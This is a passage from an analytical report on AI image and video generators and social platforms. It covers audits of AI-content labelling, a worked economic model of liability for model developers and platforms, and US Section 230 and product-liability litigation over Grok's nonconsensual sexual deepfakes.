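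OpenAI shut down the Sora app and website on 26 April 2026 and scheduled outside developers' access to end on 24 September, according to its *What to know about the Sora discontinuation*. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reported that the company wanted to narrow its focus and that Sora was using a lot of scarce computing power. The closure is therefore weak evidence about whether combining a generator with a feed was too risky.

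Without Sora's feed, OpenAI depends on other companies to recognise its output. In September, a few days before developer access was scheduled to end, Rijsbosch and colleagues tested an image from ChatGPT and a video from Sora's model, both of which carried Content Credentials. Instagram and X labelled both files, and TikTok labelled neither. YouTube, which could accept only the video, did not label it.

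### Do platforms recognise their own company's output?

Label audits are the most direct test of whether a company that owns both the model and the platform uses what it knows about its own AI content to label it. For its first audit, in October 2025, Indicator published 516 posts containing AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Besides the failures at Google and Meta, Indicator found that TikTok labelled only the AI videos made with its own in-app tool. Companies with the same ownership structure therefore got quite different results with their own content.

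The second audit, in March 2026, used more than 200 images and videos made with tools from Google, Meta and OpenAI. Every platform except Instagram had improved. LinkedIn and Pinterest scored highest at 67%, ahead of YouTube at about half and TikTok at about a third. Google, Meta and OpenAI own neither of the top two platforms, though LinkedIn's owner, Microsoft, is a major shareholder in OpenAI. A platform can evidently do well by reading other companies' marks, and sharing an owner with a generator had not helped YouTube or Instagram much.

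Rijsbosch and colleagues ran the most recent test on 21 September 2026. They asked ten AI tools for a realistic image and video of a person walking down a street, which produced 17 files because some tools could make only one of the two. They uploaded the files to Instagram, TikTok and X, and the eight videos to YouTube as well. After 24 hours the platforms had labelled 36 of the 59 uploads, or 61%. Four of the tools belonged to a company that also owned one of the platforms (counting CapCut with TikTok), and their results can be separated out:

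| Tool | Labelled on its own company's platform | Labelled on other companies' platforms |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | YouTube: 1 of 1 | 6 of 6 |
| Meta AI | Instagram: 1 of 1 | 1 of 2 |
| CapCut | TikTok: 2 of 2 | 3 of 5 |
| Grok | X: 2 of 2 | 4 of 5 |
| **Total** | **6 of 6** | **14 of 18** |

The platforms recognised all six uploads made with their own company's tools, which looks like a clear improvement on 2025, but six is a very small sample. Even if common ownership made no difference, a result this lopsided would occur by chance about 29% of the time. The test was also easy, with unaltered files from a single account and, in all but two cases, a machine-readable mark. The result shows that these platforms can now recognise their own company's output under good conditions, but it does not give a reliable rate for ordinary use.

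Ordinary use is harder to assess. The same researchers searched for posts using terms such as "war", "police" and "Trump", and examined 400 by hand. They identified 43 deepfakes, and only 14 of these (33%) carried a platform's AI label. With so few cases, the true rate for such posts could plausibly be between about 20% and nearly 50%. The reviewers counted only content with clear signs of being artificial, so they may have missed the most convincing fakes. They also did not establish which company's tool had made each deepfake. Some creators may have removed the marks on purpose, and others may have used tools that never added any.

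Platforms also make the problem worse for each other. When Rijsbosch and colleagues downloaded their test posts, most of the original marks were gone, except those that Google's and OpenAI's detectors could read. Only TikTok consistently added its own mark to the downloaded files. A company can know from its own records that its model made a picture, but the next platform to receive the picture has much less evidence of where it came from. Shared watermarks would help, and some developers are already moving toward them. OpenAI's test image, for example, carried Google's SynthID.

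### Information from the platform to the generator

X recognised both Grok files in the September test and has a distinct label for Grok's pictures, but a label does little for the victim of a fake nude. To prevent such a picture, the generator needs information from the platform, such as whether the person in the photograph has agreed to its use and what others have already complained about.

OpenAI's consent setting in Sora is the clearest example among the four companies of using information from the platform to restrict the model. ByteDance's CapCut said it would use user reports and its own monitoring to improve its blocking of copyrighted material, but no outside evidence confirms this. Google's YouTube collects the faces of people who want their likeness protected, but apparently doesn't use them to restrict Veo. There is little public evidence of anything comparable at Meta. Owning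 both the model and the platform makes it easier to share this information, but the four companies have done so unevenly.

| Company | Safeguard at generation | Safeguard at distribution | Does information pass between them? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Refusals, SynthID and Content Credentials | Automatic labels and likeness detection on YouTube | From generator to YouTube, yes; no public sign of the reverse |
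| Meta | Refusals (few tests) and a metadata tag | "AI info" labels, removal and reduced reach | From generator to Instagram, but unreliably as late as March 2026; little evidence of the reverse |
| ByteDance | Limits on real faces, blocking of copyrighted material, watermarks | TikTok's labels and private watermark | From CapCut to TikTok, yes; CapCut claims the reverse for copyright, untested |
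| OpenAI | Refusals, output checks and, in Sora, consent for Cameos | Reports and takedowns in Sora until April 2026 | Both ways inside Sora, on thin evidence; now only through marks that other platforms may read |

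## A worked model of the incentives at each layer

Safeguards cost money, including sharing information between a model and a platform. How much a company spends on preventing abusive images depends partly on how much those images cost it, and therefore on who is liable for the harm. Economists studied this problem long before generative AI, mostly for accidents, pollution and defective products.

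### Who should bear the cost

In cases such as accidents and pollution, efficiency favours putting the cost on whoever can avoid it most cheaply, known as the cheapest cost avoider, as Calabresi and Melamed argued in *Property Rules, Liability Rules, and Inalienability* (1972). If nobody is sure who that is, the cost should go to whoever can most easily get the cheapest avoider to act. The choice would matter much less if bargaining were free, because the people affected could then negotiate an efficient outcome whoever bore the cost at first. But a woman usually doesn't know that a stranger is about to alter her photograph, and she cannot bargain with the stranger, the developer and the platform.

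The obvious person to hold liable is the user who asked for the picture. *Gatekeepers* (Kraakman, 1986) considers when liability should also fall on private parties who are not the main wrongdoers or beneficiaries but can disrupt misconduct by refusing to cooperate, such as an accountant with a fraudulent client. Kraakman calls this gatekeeper liability. A developer can refuse to make a picture and a platform can refuse to carry it, so both can act as gatekeepers. A company that owns both fits the definition less well, because it supplies the tool, publishes the result and may earn money from the traffic.

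Suing users is often not enough, for a reason that *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) sets out formally. A person is "judgment proof" if they cannot pay the full amount they owe. Someone with $30,000 will treat a potential liability of $100,000 as if it were $30,000, since that is all they can lose. Such people take too little care and do risky things too often. An anonymous account holder with few assets is an extreme case.

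### Models of platforms and developers

*Holding Platforms Liable* (Hua and Spier, 2024) applies this reasoning to a platform that charges businesses for access to its users. Some businesses are safe and others are harmful. The platform cannot tell them apart at first, but it can pay to audit them and block the harmful ones it finds. If the harmful businesses can pay for all the damage they do, making them liable is enough to keep them away. If they cannot pay and the platform is immune, the platform lets them in without auditing. Making the platform liable gives it a reason to raise its price or to audit.

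A higher price works only if the harmful participants leave first. If they face little liability and value access more than others do, a higher price drives away the safe participants first, and only auditing helps. In January, X in effect raised the price of Grok's image generation by restricting it to subscribers. The Delft researchers still found abuse weeks later, as this model would predict if abusers were more willing to pay than ordinary users.

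Hua and Spier also found that the best level of platform liability can be lower than the full harm. When harmful participants pay nothing themselves and auditing is the only remedy, their formula reduces to:

Platform's expected payment = expected harm − extra benefit to the harmful participant

The "extra benefit" is how much more a harmful participant gains from access than a safe one does. The platform ignores this benefit when it blocks someone, so full liability would make it audit too much. This reasoning is sound for a business that sells something useful but risky, but much weaker for a man who enjoys making fake nude images from a classmate's photograph, since few people would think society loses anything when he is denied that enjoyment.

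Buyers on an online marketplace pay less for a product if they know it is risky, which gives the platform some reason to remove dangerous goods even without liability. The person shown in a fake nude has bought nothing and has no such influence. Platforms tend to neglect harm to people who do not use them, according to *The economics of platform liability* (Lefouili and Madio, 2022). Even a victim who does use the platform may find it hard to leave, because her contacts would have to move too.

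Liability can also change what a company chooses to own. Lefouili and Madio argued that a marketplace facing more liability for other sellers' goods might sell more goods itself, since it can inspect its own stock. A social network liable for AI fakes might similarly prefer to build its own generator, whose output it can control and recognise, and restrict everyone else's. Zennyo (2023), in *Should Platforms be Held Liable for Defective Third-Party Goods?*, found that compulsory platform liability is less likely to help consumers when the platform also sells its own products. This is evidence against stricter liability for such companies, but it concerns buyers of defective goods, not bystanders.

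Unlike these models, *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) separates the company that builds an AI system from the one that adapts it. A general-purpose developer moves first, and a specialist then adapts its model. Both can invest in safety, and they share the revenue, which rises with the safety of the finished product. A regulator can set a minimum safety level for either company or both.

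A weak minimum safety standard that applies only to the specialist can make the product less safe. In the simplest version of the model, with equal costs and an even split of revenue, the developer raises safety to 0.25 without regulation and the specialist brings it up to 0.5. If the regulator requires the specialist to reach 0.4, the developer can invest nothing, knowing that the specialist will have to reach 0.4 alone. The final product is then less safe than without the rule, and the developer makes more money.

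Minimums for both companies can avoid this. If the developer must reach 0.5 and the specialist must reach 1, safety doubles and both companies earn more than they did without regulation. Neither would have invested that much alone, because neither could trust the other to do its share. By the same formulas, a single company that owned both stages would choose 0.5 and 1 without regulation, since it would keep all the revenue from its investment.

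This seems to favour integration, but it assumes that customers pay more for safer products. Businesses buying a medical chatbot may well pay more. Grok's image editing attracted many users because it would make pictures that other tools refused, so its safeguards probably reduced demand, at least in the short term. The following example therefore assumes that safeguards only cost the company money, and that liability is its only reason to adopt them.

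### An example with two safeguards

This example uses made-up numbers. It is not taken from the papers above and does not estimate the harm Grok caused. Users make 1,000 abusive requests. The model blocks a share *m* of them and makes one image for each of the rest. The platform stops a share *d* of those images before they spread. Each image does 4 units of harm when the model makes it, for instance because the user keeps it or sends it to the victim, and 6 more if it spreads.

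The safeguards cost 6,000*m*² at the generation layer and 3,000*d*² at the distribution layer. The squares mean that each further improvement costs more than the last. Explicit requests are cheap to block, and innocent-sounding ones are much harder. The total cost to society is the harm plus the cost of the safeguards:

Total cost = 1,000(1 − *m*)[4 + 6(1 − *d*)] + 6,000*m*² + 3,000*d*²

At the lowest total cost, spending slightly more on either safeguard would cost exactly as much as the harm it prevented. Setting the derivative with respect to each safeguard to zero gives two first-order conditions:

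For the model: 12,000*m* = 1,000(10 − 6*d*)

For the platform: 6,000*d* = 6,000(1 − *m*), or *d* = 1 − *m*

The left side of each condition is the cost of a little more prevention, and the right side is the harm it avoids. The two safeguards are partial substitutes because the more harm one prevents, the less is left for the other to prevent. Putting the second condition into the first gives *m* = 2/3 and *d* = 1/3, for a total cost of about 5,667. The model makes about 333 images, and 222 of them spread.

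A company that owns both layers and is liable for all the harm would choose these levels, because its own costs are then the same as society's. Other rules give worse results:

| Who is liable, and for what | Blocked by the model | Stopped by the platform | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One company, for all the harm | 2/3 | 1/3 | 5,667 |
| Two companies, each for harm at its own layer | 1/3 | 2/3 | 6,000 |
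| Liability for spread only, one company or two | None | All | 7,000 |
| Liability for creation only, one company or two | 1/3 | None | 7,333 |
| No liability | None | None | 10,000 |

When the two companies are separate, the developer pays only the 4 units for creation. It ignores the harm from spreading, so it blocks half as many requests as it should. The platform works harder to compensate, and the same 222 images spread, but the model makes twice as many in the first place.

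If the law penalises only spreading, an integrated company does nothing at the generation layer. Its platform can stop every image for 3,000, so blocking requests would not reduce its liability any further. The model still makes all 1,000 images, and nobody is liable for the 4,000 units of harm to their victims. If the law penalises only creation, the company has no reason to run any safeguards on its platform.

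The integrated company reaches 5,667 only if someone inside it considers both layers together. A company whose moderators struggle to reach the model's developers, as X's did, might behave more like two separate companies, at least until the cost of liability forced it to reorganise.

In economic terms, the integrated company in this example needs to pay only once for the same picture, since it already counts the harm at both layers. If it had to pay twice for spreading, its model would block every request and the total cost would rise to 6,000. Two separate companies would reach the best outcome if both had to pay in full for the harm from spreading and the developer also had to pay for the harm from creation. Each would then account for all the harm it could prevent, although together they would pay more than the victims had lost.

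Comparing the costs of safeguards is not enough to identify the cheapest cost avoider. In this example, generation safeguards cost twice as much as platform ones, but they are the better choice if the law can target only one layer, because blocking a request prevents both kinds of harm. Making the developer liable for all 10 units, with no safeguards on the platform, would give a total of 5,833, which is better than the result when two separate companies are each liable for their own layer.

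### Adding revenue from the images

So far the company has earned nothing from abusive images. In an earlier paper, Hua and Spier (2023), in *Platform Liability Rules*, noted that more participation brings a platform more advertising and data revenue but also magnifies the harm. Suppose that each image that spreads earns the platform's owner 1 unit, which does not count as a benefit to society. The totals become:

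| What the law makes companies pay for | Separate companies | Integrated company |
|---|---|---|
| Creation and spread | 6,037 | 5,686 |
| Spread only | 7,083 | 6,675 |
| Creation only | 7,333 | 7,875 |

If the law covers all the harm, the integrated company still does better than separate ones. Each image that spreads now costs it 5 units instead of 6, so it takes slightly less care, but it still considers both layers. Charging it 7 units for each one would cancel out the revenue and restore the best outcome.

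If the platform is immune from liability for spread, the order reverses. A separate developer earns nothing from the platform's traffic, so it still blocks a third of requests. The integrated company pays 4 units for each image it makes but earns 1 back when the image spreads, so it acts as if each image cost only 3. It blocks a quarter of requests, and 750 images spread instead of 667. If each image earned 4 units or more, the integrated company would block nothing and the total would reach 10,000, while the separate developer would still block a third of requests.

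Integration therefore strengthens the incentives that the liability rule creates. A company that has to pay for all the harm will use both layers to reduce it, while one that can profit from the platform without liability will loosen its model's restrictions to increase the platform's revenue. A rule can therefore work tolerably well for separate companies and fail once they merge. The size of the effect depends on the revenue, and with no revenue, ownership made no difference to the result under immunity.

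SpaceX's accounts do not report income from abusive images separately, so it is unclear how much such an image earns. The costs of a scandal could exceed that income even under immunity, but the traffic arrives immediately, while a fine may take years or never come.

### When platforms are bad at finding images

The example assumes that a platform can stop every image for 3,000 units, which is optimistic because hash matching handles new pictures poorly. Suppose the platform's safeguards cost four times as much, or 12,000*d*². The best approach is then to block about 81% of requests at the generation layer and have the platform stop only about 5% of the remaining images. The total cost is 5,810, barely more than before.

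Separate companies do much worse. If each is liable for its own layer, the developer still blocks only a third of requests and the total rises to 7,000. If the law penalises only spreading, the developer does nothing, the platform stops a quarter of the images, and the total is 9,250. Under the same rule, an integrated company has a total of 6,571, because it can no longer rely on catching everything later and starts blocking requests to protect itself. A rule that penalises only spreading is therefore less damaging for an integrated company when its platform is bad at detection, if we ignore revenue from the images.

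### When nobody knows the size of the harm

No court can set an exact monetary value on the humiliation caused by a fake nude. But if the company cares only about average costs, this uncertainty alone does not change the result. The company would take the same precautions whether the image's spread was certain to cost it 6 units or equally likely to cost it 2 or 10.

A consistent error does matter. If courts awarded half the true harm, a fully liable integrated company would block a third of requests and stop a third of the remaining images, for a total of 6,333. The same would happen if courts awarded the right amount but only half the victims found out and sued. Doubling the award would correct for the missing lawsuits, but if every victim sued, it would make the company block all requests, for a total of 6,000.

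### Over-blocking lawful speech

Those numbers, which make too much liability look safer than too little, leave out people with lawful requests. A filter strict enough to catch nearly every abusive edit will also reject some political satire, medical images and family photographs. Lefouili and Madio warned that platforms will remove lawful material in a "grey area" if they are unlikely to be sued for wrongful removal. They also cited a British government assessment that found only 15% to 33% of the content moderated by four large social networks was likely to be illegal. Much of the rest probably broke the companies' own rules, so the figures show how much moderation goes beyond the law rather than how often the companies made mistakes.

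Suppose blocking abusive requests also imposes a loss of 3,000*m*² on lawful users, none of which the company bears. The best outcome now has the developer block a third of requests and the platform stop two-thirds of the rest, for a total of 6,333. The fully liable integrated company ignores the loss to lawful users and still blocks two-thirds of requests, which brings the total to 7,000. Separate companies that are each liable for their own layer happen to reach the best outcome, because the developer blocks too little by ignoring spreading and too much by ignoring lawful users, and the two errors cancel. Double damages would raise the total to 9,000.

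Over-blocking is the strongest challenge to full liability in the example. One answer is to reduce the charge where it occurs. If the integrated company paid 2 units instead of 4 for each image its model made, and still paid 6 for each one that spread, it would choose the best levels at both layers. Another answer is to give people an effective way to challenge wrongful refusals, so the company bears some of the cost of its mistakes.

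The result depends heavily on who bears the loss from over-blocking. Hua and Spier reached nearly the opposite conclusion about screening errors. In their model, a platform loses revenue whenever it wrongly excludes a safe business, so it already has a reason to be lenient, and the best level of liability is at least as high as it would be without errors. A developer with paying subscribers also has a reason to be lenient, since customers may cancel if its tool refuses ordinary requests. But it has much less to lose from refusing a controversial satirist or removing a post that few people would have seen.

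The right balance also depends on the type of image. Few lawful requests involve undressing a recognisable person in someone else's photograph, so a filter aimed at those edits should block little lawful speech. A blanket ban on real faces, like CapCut's, blocks much more of it.

### When the company cannot pay

Full liability works only if the company has enough assets. In the original example, the integrated company spends 3,000 on safeguards and pays 2,667 in damages, for a total of 5,667. If the legal entity that owes the damages has only 5,000, it is cheaper to spend nothing on safeguards and lose everything it has. The total cost to society is then 10,000. Spending on safeguards falls straight to zero because the example treats the harm as certain. In Shavell's model, accidents are uncertain, so care rises gradually with a company's assets.

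A negligence rule, under which a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care, is more robust to limited assets. Suppose reasonable care means blocking two-thirds of requests and stopping a third of what remains. Taking that care costs 3,000 and removes all liability, so any company with more than 3,000 to lose would do it. Under strict liability, where a company pays for harm however careful it was, it would take that care only if it had more than 5,667 to lose. Shavell proved more generally that injurers start taking proper care at a lower level of assets under negligence than under strict liability.

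Negligence also has drawbacks. A court has to know what reasonable care is at both layers, and the victim has to prove that the company fell short, although the company holds the prompts, filter settings and moderation records. Victims would also bear the 2,667 units of harm that remain when the company has taken reasonable care. Since the company would not pay for that harm, it might keep offering an image tool that did more damage than it was worth.

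## Host immunity and product liability: whose content is the model's output?

In the worked example, how carefully an integrated company acted depended on whether it was liable for making an image, for spreading it, or for both. In the United States, that liability depends largely on the country's host immunity rule, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Courts have applied it for almost thirty years to websites that carry their users' words and pictures, but they have much less experience with pictures that a website's own chatbot made.

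### How Section 230 works

The main provision, section 230(c)(1), bars treating a "provider or user of an interactive computer service" as the publisher or speaker of information that "another information content provider" supplied. A company relying on it must show that it provides such a service, that the claim treats it as a publisher or speaker, and that someone else supplied the information.

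X clearly provides an interactive computer service, because the term covers almost anything that gives many people access to a server. Grok's app and website probably qualify too.

Whether a claim treats the company as a publisher depends on what the plaintiff thinks it should have done. In the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, Section 230 bars a claim if the duty behind it would necessarily require a company to monitor, alter or remove other people's content, as Douglas (2026) explained for the majority in *Computer & Communications Industry Association v. Paxton*.

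The hard question for Grok is whether someone else provided the information. Congress defined an information content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information, so a picture can have more than one provider. Even if a user asked for the picture, the company may also be partly responsible for it, and the company has no immunity for information it helped to develop.

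The leading case on those words is Fair Housing Council v. Roommates.com, decided in 2008 by the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states. Roommates.com matched people who had a spare room with people who wanted one. It made users state their sex, their sexual orientation and whether they had children, and it used the answers to decide which listings each person saw. Housing groups argued that this was unlawful discrimination. The court held that the site had helped to develop the answers because it wrote the questions and required a reply. But the site kept its immunity for a blank "additional comments" box, where some users had volunteered discriminatory remarks. Under the court's "material contribution" test, a service develops content if it contributes materially to what makes the content unlawful, and offering a neutral tool is not enough.

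A platform that loses immunity can still win the case. Roommates.com won four years later, when the same court held that housing discrimination law did not cover the choice of a flatmate. Section 230 has no effect on federal criminal law, including CSAM offences, or on intellectual property law.

### A user's upload and Grok's reply

If someone makes a fake nude with another company's tool and uploads it to X, X is almost certainly immune from a claim that it should have caught the picture or removed it sooner, because the uploader provided the picture and the claim would treat X as a publisher. On this reasoning, X would not have been liable to Taylor Swift in an ordinary negligence suit for leaving the most popular fake of her up for 17 hours.

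Section 230 can still apply when a platform uses AI in moderation. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025), a federal court in California held in Ryan v. X Corp. that Section 230 protected X when it suspended a user's account, even though an AI system had allegedly picked the account. That system sorted accounts and did not generate content.

Suppose a user replies to a stranger's photograph by asking Grok to undress the woman in it, and Grok's account posts the result. xAI's best argument is that the user is the author. The user chooses the victim and the photograph and decides what should happen to it, and Grok carries out the instruction as it would an innocent one. On this view Grok resembles the blank comment box. The judges in Roommates.com also thought that an ordinary search engine did nothing unlawful when someone used it to look for a "white roommate". Gizmodo recalled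 that a pro-Musk account made a similar argument during the winter surge, writing that criticism of Grok was "like blaming a pen for writing something bad". If everything that software generates counts as the company's own content, a platform might also lose protection for machine translations and automatic captions of its users' posts.

The plaintiffs' best argument is that the model adds the part of the picture that makes it unlawful. The woman posted a clothed picture of herself and the requester typed a few words, but neither supplied the naked body. The Roommates.com judges explained that a website that corrects the spelling in a user's message keeps its immunity, but one that deletes the "not" from a sentence stating that somebody did not steal an artwork has helped to create the libel. Undressing someone in a photograph is much more like deleting the "not". xAI also made choices that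 no pen maker does, such as which requests Grok would refuse and whether to offer a "spicy mode". One proposed class action goes further and alleges that xAI trains Grok on its own abusive outputs, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*. If the plaintiff can prove that, it will be hard to call the model a neutral tool.

The plaintiffs seem to have the stronger argument for edited photographs. Their argument is weaker when the user supplies the unlawful part, for instance by typing out a libel and telling Grok to repeat it word for word. Long and detailed prompts fall in between. In the main suits over Grok's images, courts have so far ruled only on other matters, and the question remains open.

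Corporate structure could also affect immunity. Section 230 refers to information from "another" provider, and X Corp. and the company that develops Grok have stayed separate legal entities. X Corp. could therefore argue that it merely hosted a reply supplied by its affiliate, which would leave the developer exposed to liability and the platform immune, much as if the two were unrelated. Plaintiffs could answer that X Corp. was responsible "in part" because it placed the editing button under people's photographs and let Grok post the results. A single legal entity that both trained Grok and ran X could not argue that it merely hosted an affiliate's reply.

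### When X recommends the picture

X may also recommend Grok's reply in other people's feeds. This matters little for immunity if a court has found that the company helped make the picture, because Section 230 would not protect the company for that picture anyway. Recommendation matters more when somebody else provided the content, as with an uploaded picture made with another tool or a Grok reply that a court attributes to the user.

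American courts disagree about whether a platform's recommendations are its own speech. In Anderson v. TikTok (2024), a mother sued after her ten-year-old daughter died attempting a choking "challenge" that TikTok had shown her on its For You page. Shortly before the ruling, in Moody v. NetChoice, the Supreme Court had treated a platform's curation of its feed as expression that the First Amendment can protect. The Third Circuit, which covers Pennsylvania, New Jersey and Delaware, reasoned that if TikTok's recommendations were its own speech under the First Amendment, they were also its own speech under Section 230. It let the mother's claims proceed without deciding whether TikTok was liable.

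The Fifth Circuit took the opposite view in July 2026. Douglas called the premise of Anderson flawed because the First Amendment can shield a platform's editorial choices from regulation while Section 230 shields the same choices from lawsuits over third-party content. Judge James Ho dissented, arguing that curation is always the platform's own speech. On Ho's reading, X could be liable for promoting a fake nude that a user had made elsewhere and uploaded. Under the majority's approach, it probably would not be, at least if the claim amounted to a demand for better filtering.

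### Other people's deepfakes and the company's own

X has done well in court when states have tried to make it police what its users post. California's AB 2655 would have required large platforms to remove deepfakes of political candidates near elections if users reported them. X joined a challenge that Christopher Kohls had started after making an AI parody of Kamala Harris. In August 2025, Judge John Mendez granted the challengers summary judgment, a decision on the merits without a trial (Spoto, 2025, *Musk-Challenged California Anti-Deepfake Law Struck by Judge*).

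Mendez relied on Section 230 and left the free speech arguments aside. "They don't have anything to do with these videos," the judge wrote of the platforms, according to the Washington Examiner's *Court sides with Musk, X on California law restricting election-related AI deepfakes*. That was a fair description of X's part in Kohls's video, but it would not fit a video that Grok had made and Grok's own account had posted.

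The Fifth Circuit's July decision concerned H.B. 18, a Texas law that required social networks to keep known minors away from material promoting self-harm, bullying and sexual exploitation, among other things. Texas argued that the law created a duty to act rather than punishing anyone for harm done by a post. Douglas replied that states could then rewrite their ordinary tort law as a list of duties and leave Section 230 with no effect. The court conceded that rulings like this may make Section 230 look like a "get-out-of-jail free card", a phrase from Justice Thomas. The court was reviewing a preliminary injunction, so it decided only that the trade associations challenging the filtering rule were likely to win.

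The same court had earlier upheld a Texas rule requiring pornographic websites to check visitors' ages, because the rule filtered the audience and not the content. A duty to stop Grok from making nude pictures of real people might survive for a similar reason, since it would not require xAI to remove any user's post. xAI could object that it would have to inspect users' prompts and photographs, but refusing to edit a photograph removes nothing already published. Minnesota's ban on nudification tools also applies to the making of images, and in September a judge refused for a second time to block it, according to *Judge again denies X.AI’s attempt to block Minnesota’s AI nudification ban* (Minnesota Attorney General's Office, 2026).

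### Claims that the product is defective

Plaintiffs can also try to avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design instead of its content. The main precedent is the Ninth Circuit's 2021 decision in Lemmon v. Snap. Snapchat had a filter that displayed the user's speed, and the parents of young men who died in a high-speed crash claimed that it encouraged reckless driving. The court let their negligent design claim proceed because Snap could have changed the filter without altering anyone's posts, and the danger did not depend on what any post contained. Douglas, despite a broad view of the immunity, cited Lemmon as the kind of claim that might be decided differently.

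Calling a platform feature defective does not by itself overcome Section 230 or the First Amendment. In Bogard v. TikTok, several plaintiffs claimed that the reporting tools on TikTok and YouTube were defective because they did not get harmful videos removed. The obvious way to fix the alleged defect was to remove more of other people's videos. According to King & Spalding (2025), which represented TikTok, a federal magistrate judge in California dismissed the case in December 2025 without permission to amend it, finding the claims largely blocked by Section 230 and the First Amendment.

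Many cases fall between these two. In California's coordinated litigation over social media and young people, parts of the complaint could be read as attacks on third-party content, but the court allowed a negligence claim because Section 230 did not bar several of its theories (*Courts Ruling re Defendants Motion to Strike Third Party Misconduct*, 2024). A plaintiff in Los Angeles later won a verdict against Meta and Google for harm to her mental health. Law360's *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict* reports that Meta asked the judge to throw out the verdict, arguing that she was addicted to other people's content and not to the platforms. Plaintiffs in those cases have to separate the harm done by an endless feed from the harm done by the posts in it. Someone suing over a Grok image doesn't have to do this, because the tool's output itself injured her.

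The closest precedent involving a chatbot is Garcia v. Character Technologies. Megan Garcia sued Character.AI, its two founders and Google after her teenage son, who had become deeply attached to one of its chatbots, killed himself. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway, in Florida, refused almost all of the defendants' requests to dismiss, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, which is written from the plaintiff's side. Conway treated the app as a product for claims about defects in its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. She let the claim against Google continue partly because Google had allegedly supplied a component.

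Garcia is of limited help on immunity because Character.AI relied on the First Amendment at that stage, not Section 230, and the parties agreed to settle in January 2026, before any trial.

A design claim over Grok would have some good evidence. Plaintiffs in many states have to show that a safer design was feasible, and the refusals by rival models in the Reuters tests suggest that it was. X's safety staff had reportedly warned of this misuse, so xAI would find it hard to call the abuse unforeseeable. But a court might decide that software is a service rather than a product, that humiliation without physical injury falls outside product liability, or that a user's deliberate misconduct caused the harm. xAI could win on any of these grounds even if it lost its Section 230 immunity.

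### The suits against xAI

The California class action shows how differently the two layers can figure in a claim. The complaint, filed in January 2026, alleged that xAI had failed to adopt safeguards and chosen to profit from demand for humiliating images, according to Bloomberg Law's *Grok Maker xAI Faces Non-Consensual Sexual Deepfake Class Suit* (2026). One plaintiff, from South Carolina, posted a fully clothed photograph of herself on 2 January and found the next day that Grok had altered it and published the result. Another, from Ohio, claims that Grok posted at least six altered pictures of her in two days. A man from New Jersey found two. All three reported the images to X, according to KQED's *Elon Musk’s AI Company Asks San José to Halt Lawsuit*.

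The fourth plaintiff, whom the court papers call South Carolina Roe, is not alleged to use X. She claims that her father used Grok to make sexual images from pictures of her as a minor, and those images never appeared on X. A platform's immunity as a host has little to do with her claim, which concerns only what the model made.

xAI asked the court to pause the case during related criminal proceedings and to move it to Texas. X's terms have directed users to sue in northern Texas since November 2024, and KQED noted that three judges in the same California district had already enforced that clause. The judge refused both requests, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. In July the court had also let the plaintiffs keep their names secret, finding their fear of retaliation reasonable, as Kim (2026), in *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit,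 Judge Says*, reported. These are procedural rulings, and none of them decides whether xAI is liable.

Where a case is heard could still affect who wins it. Federal judges in California must follow Roommates.com and Lemmon, while those in Texas must follow the Fifth Circuit's broader view of immunity. An integrated company may also have two sets of terms to rely on, which may lead to different results, though someone like Roe may have accepted neither. In a separate privacy suit, a California judge refused to send a Grok user's case to Texas because Grok's screens did not give clear enough notice of its terms, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*.

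Ashley St. Clair, the mother of one of Musk's children, has had less success in choosing her court. Bloomberg Law's *Ashley St. Clair Sues Elon Musk’s xAI Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026) reports that she sued in New York on 15 January, alleging that Grok had made sexual images from real photographs of her, some taken when she was a child, and that xAI failed to remove them after she complained. xAI responded by suing her in Texas, claiming that she had broken its terms of service by suing in New York, according to Law360's *X.AI Says Suit Against Mother Of Musk's Child Should Go On*.

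Mealey's *Federal Judge Won't Stay Transfer Of Case Targeting Grok's Sexual Images* (2026) reported that by July a New York judge had declined to delay the transfer to Texas of a case matching hers. The judge found that the plaintiff was unlikely to succeed "on the merits" of her petition asking a higher court to stop the transfer. That finding did not concern her claims about the images.

In March, three teenagers from Tennessee filed another class action in California, alleging that Grok was used to make sexual images of them. By July their lawyers had added two more plaintiffs, who allege that relatives or others used the Grok app to turn family photographs into CSAM. One is a woman in Wyoming whose stepfather allegedly made about 7,000 sexual images and videos from a single photograph, according to WHYY's *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*.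 The plaintiffs want money and better guardrails. They also accuse the company of failing to report suspected abuse as federal law requires and of obstructing a police investigation.

The amended complaint names a second developer, Stability AI. According to the plaintiffs' law firm, Lieff Cabraser, Stability AI released open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. The firm alleges that these models were trained on CSAM and became the basis for other companies' "nudify" apps. Stability AI has no social network like X, so the plaintiffs are suing both companies for what they did as developers, and their theory doesn't depend on Musk owning X. The case was still at the pleading stage in July, with no decision on liability.

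Public authorities have sued over the company's conduct as both model developer and platform. Baltimore filed a suit, and on 23 November Virginia and Oregon became the first states to sue over the images. The two states allege that SpaceX promoted Grok's spicy mode without proper guardrails and misled people about its safety, according to *Virginia and Oregon sue Musk's SpaceX over Grok's sexual deepfakes* (Stanciuc, 2026). Oregon's attorney general accused the company of letting Grok and X "create, host, and share" the material. The claim about misleading statements may be the least vulnerable to a Section 230 defense, because a company's promises about its own product are its own words. But that claim wouldn't reach a company that had made no such promises.

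xAI has meanwhile acted on its view that users are to blame. In July it sued a user in South Carolina over abusive material made with Grok, a move that Techdirt's *xAI, Which Is Being Sued Over Grok’s CSAM Problem, Sues a User* (2026) pointed out came while xAI was defending claims over the same problem. Winning that suit would not clear the company. A user can be wholly to blame for asking, and the developer can still be responsible "in part" for what its model made.

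### Hosts and speakers in European law

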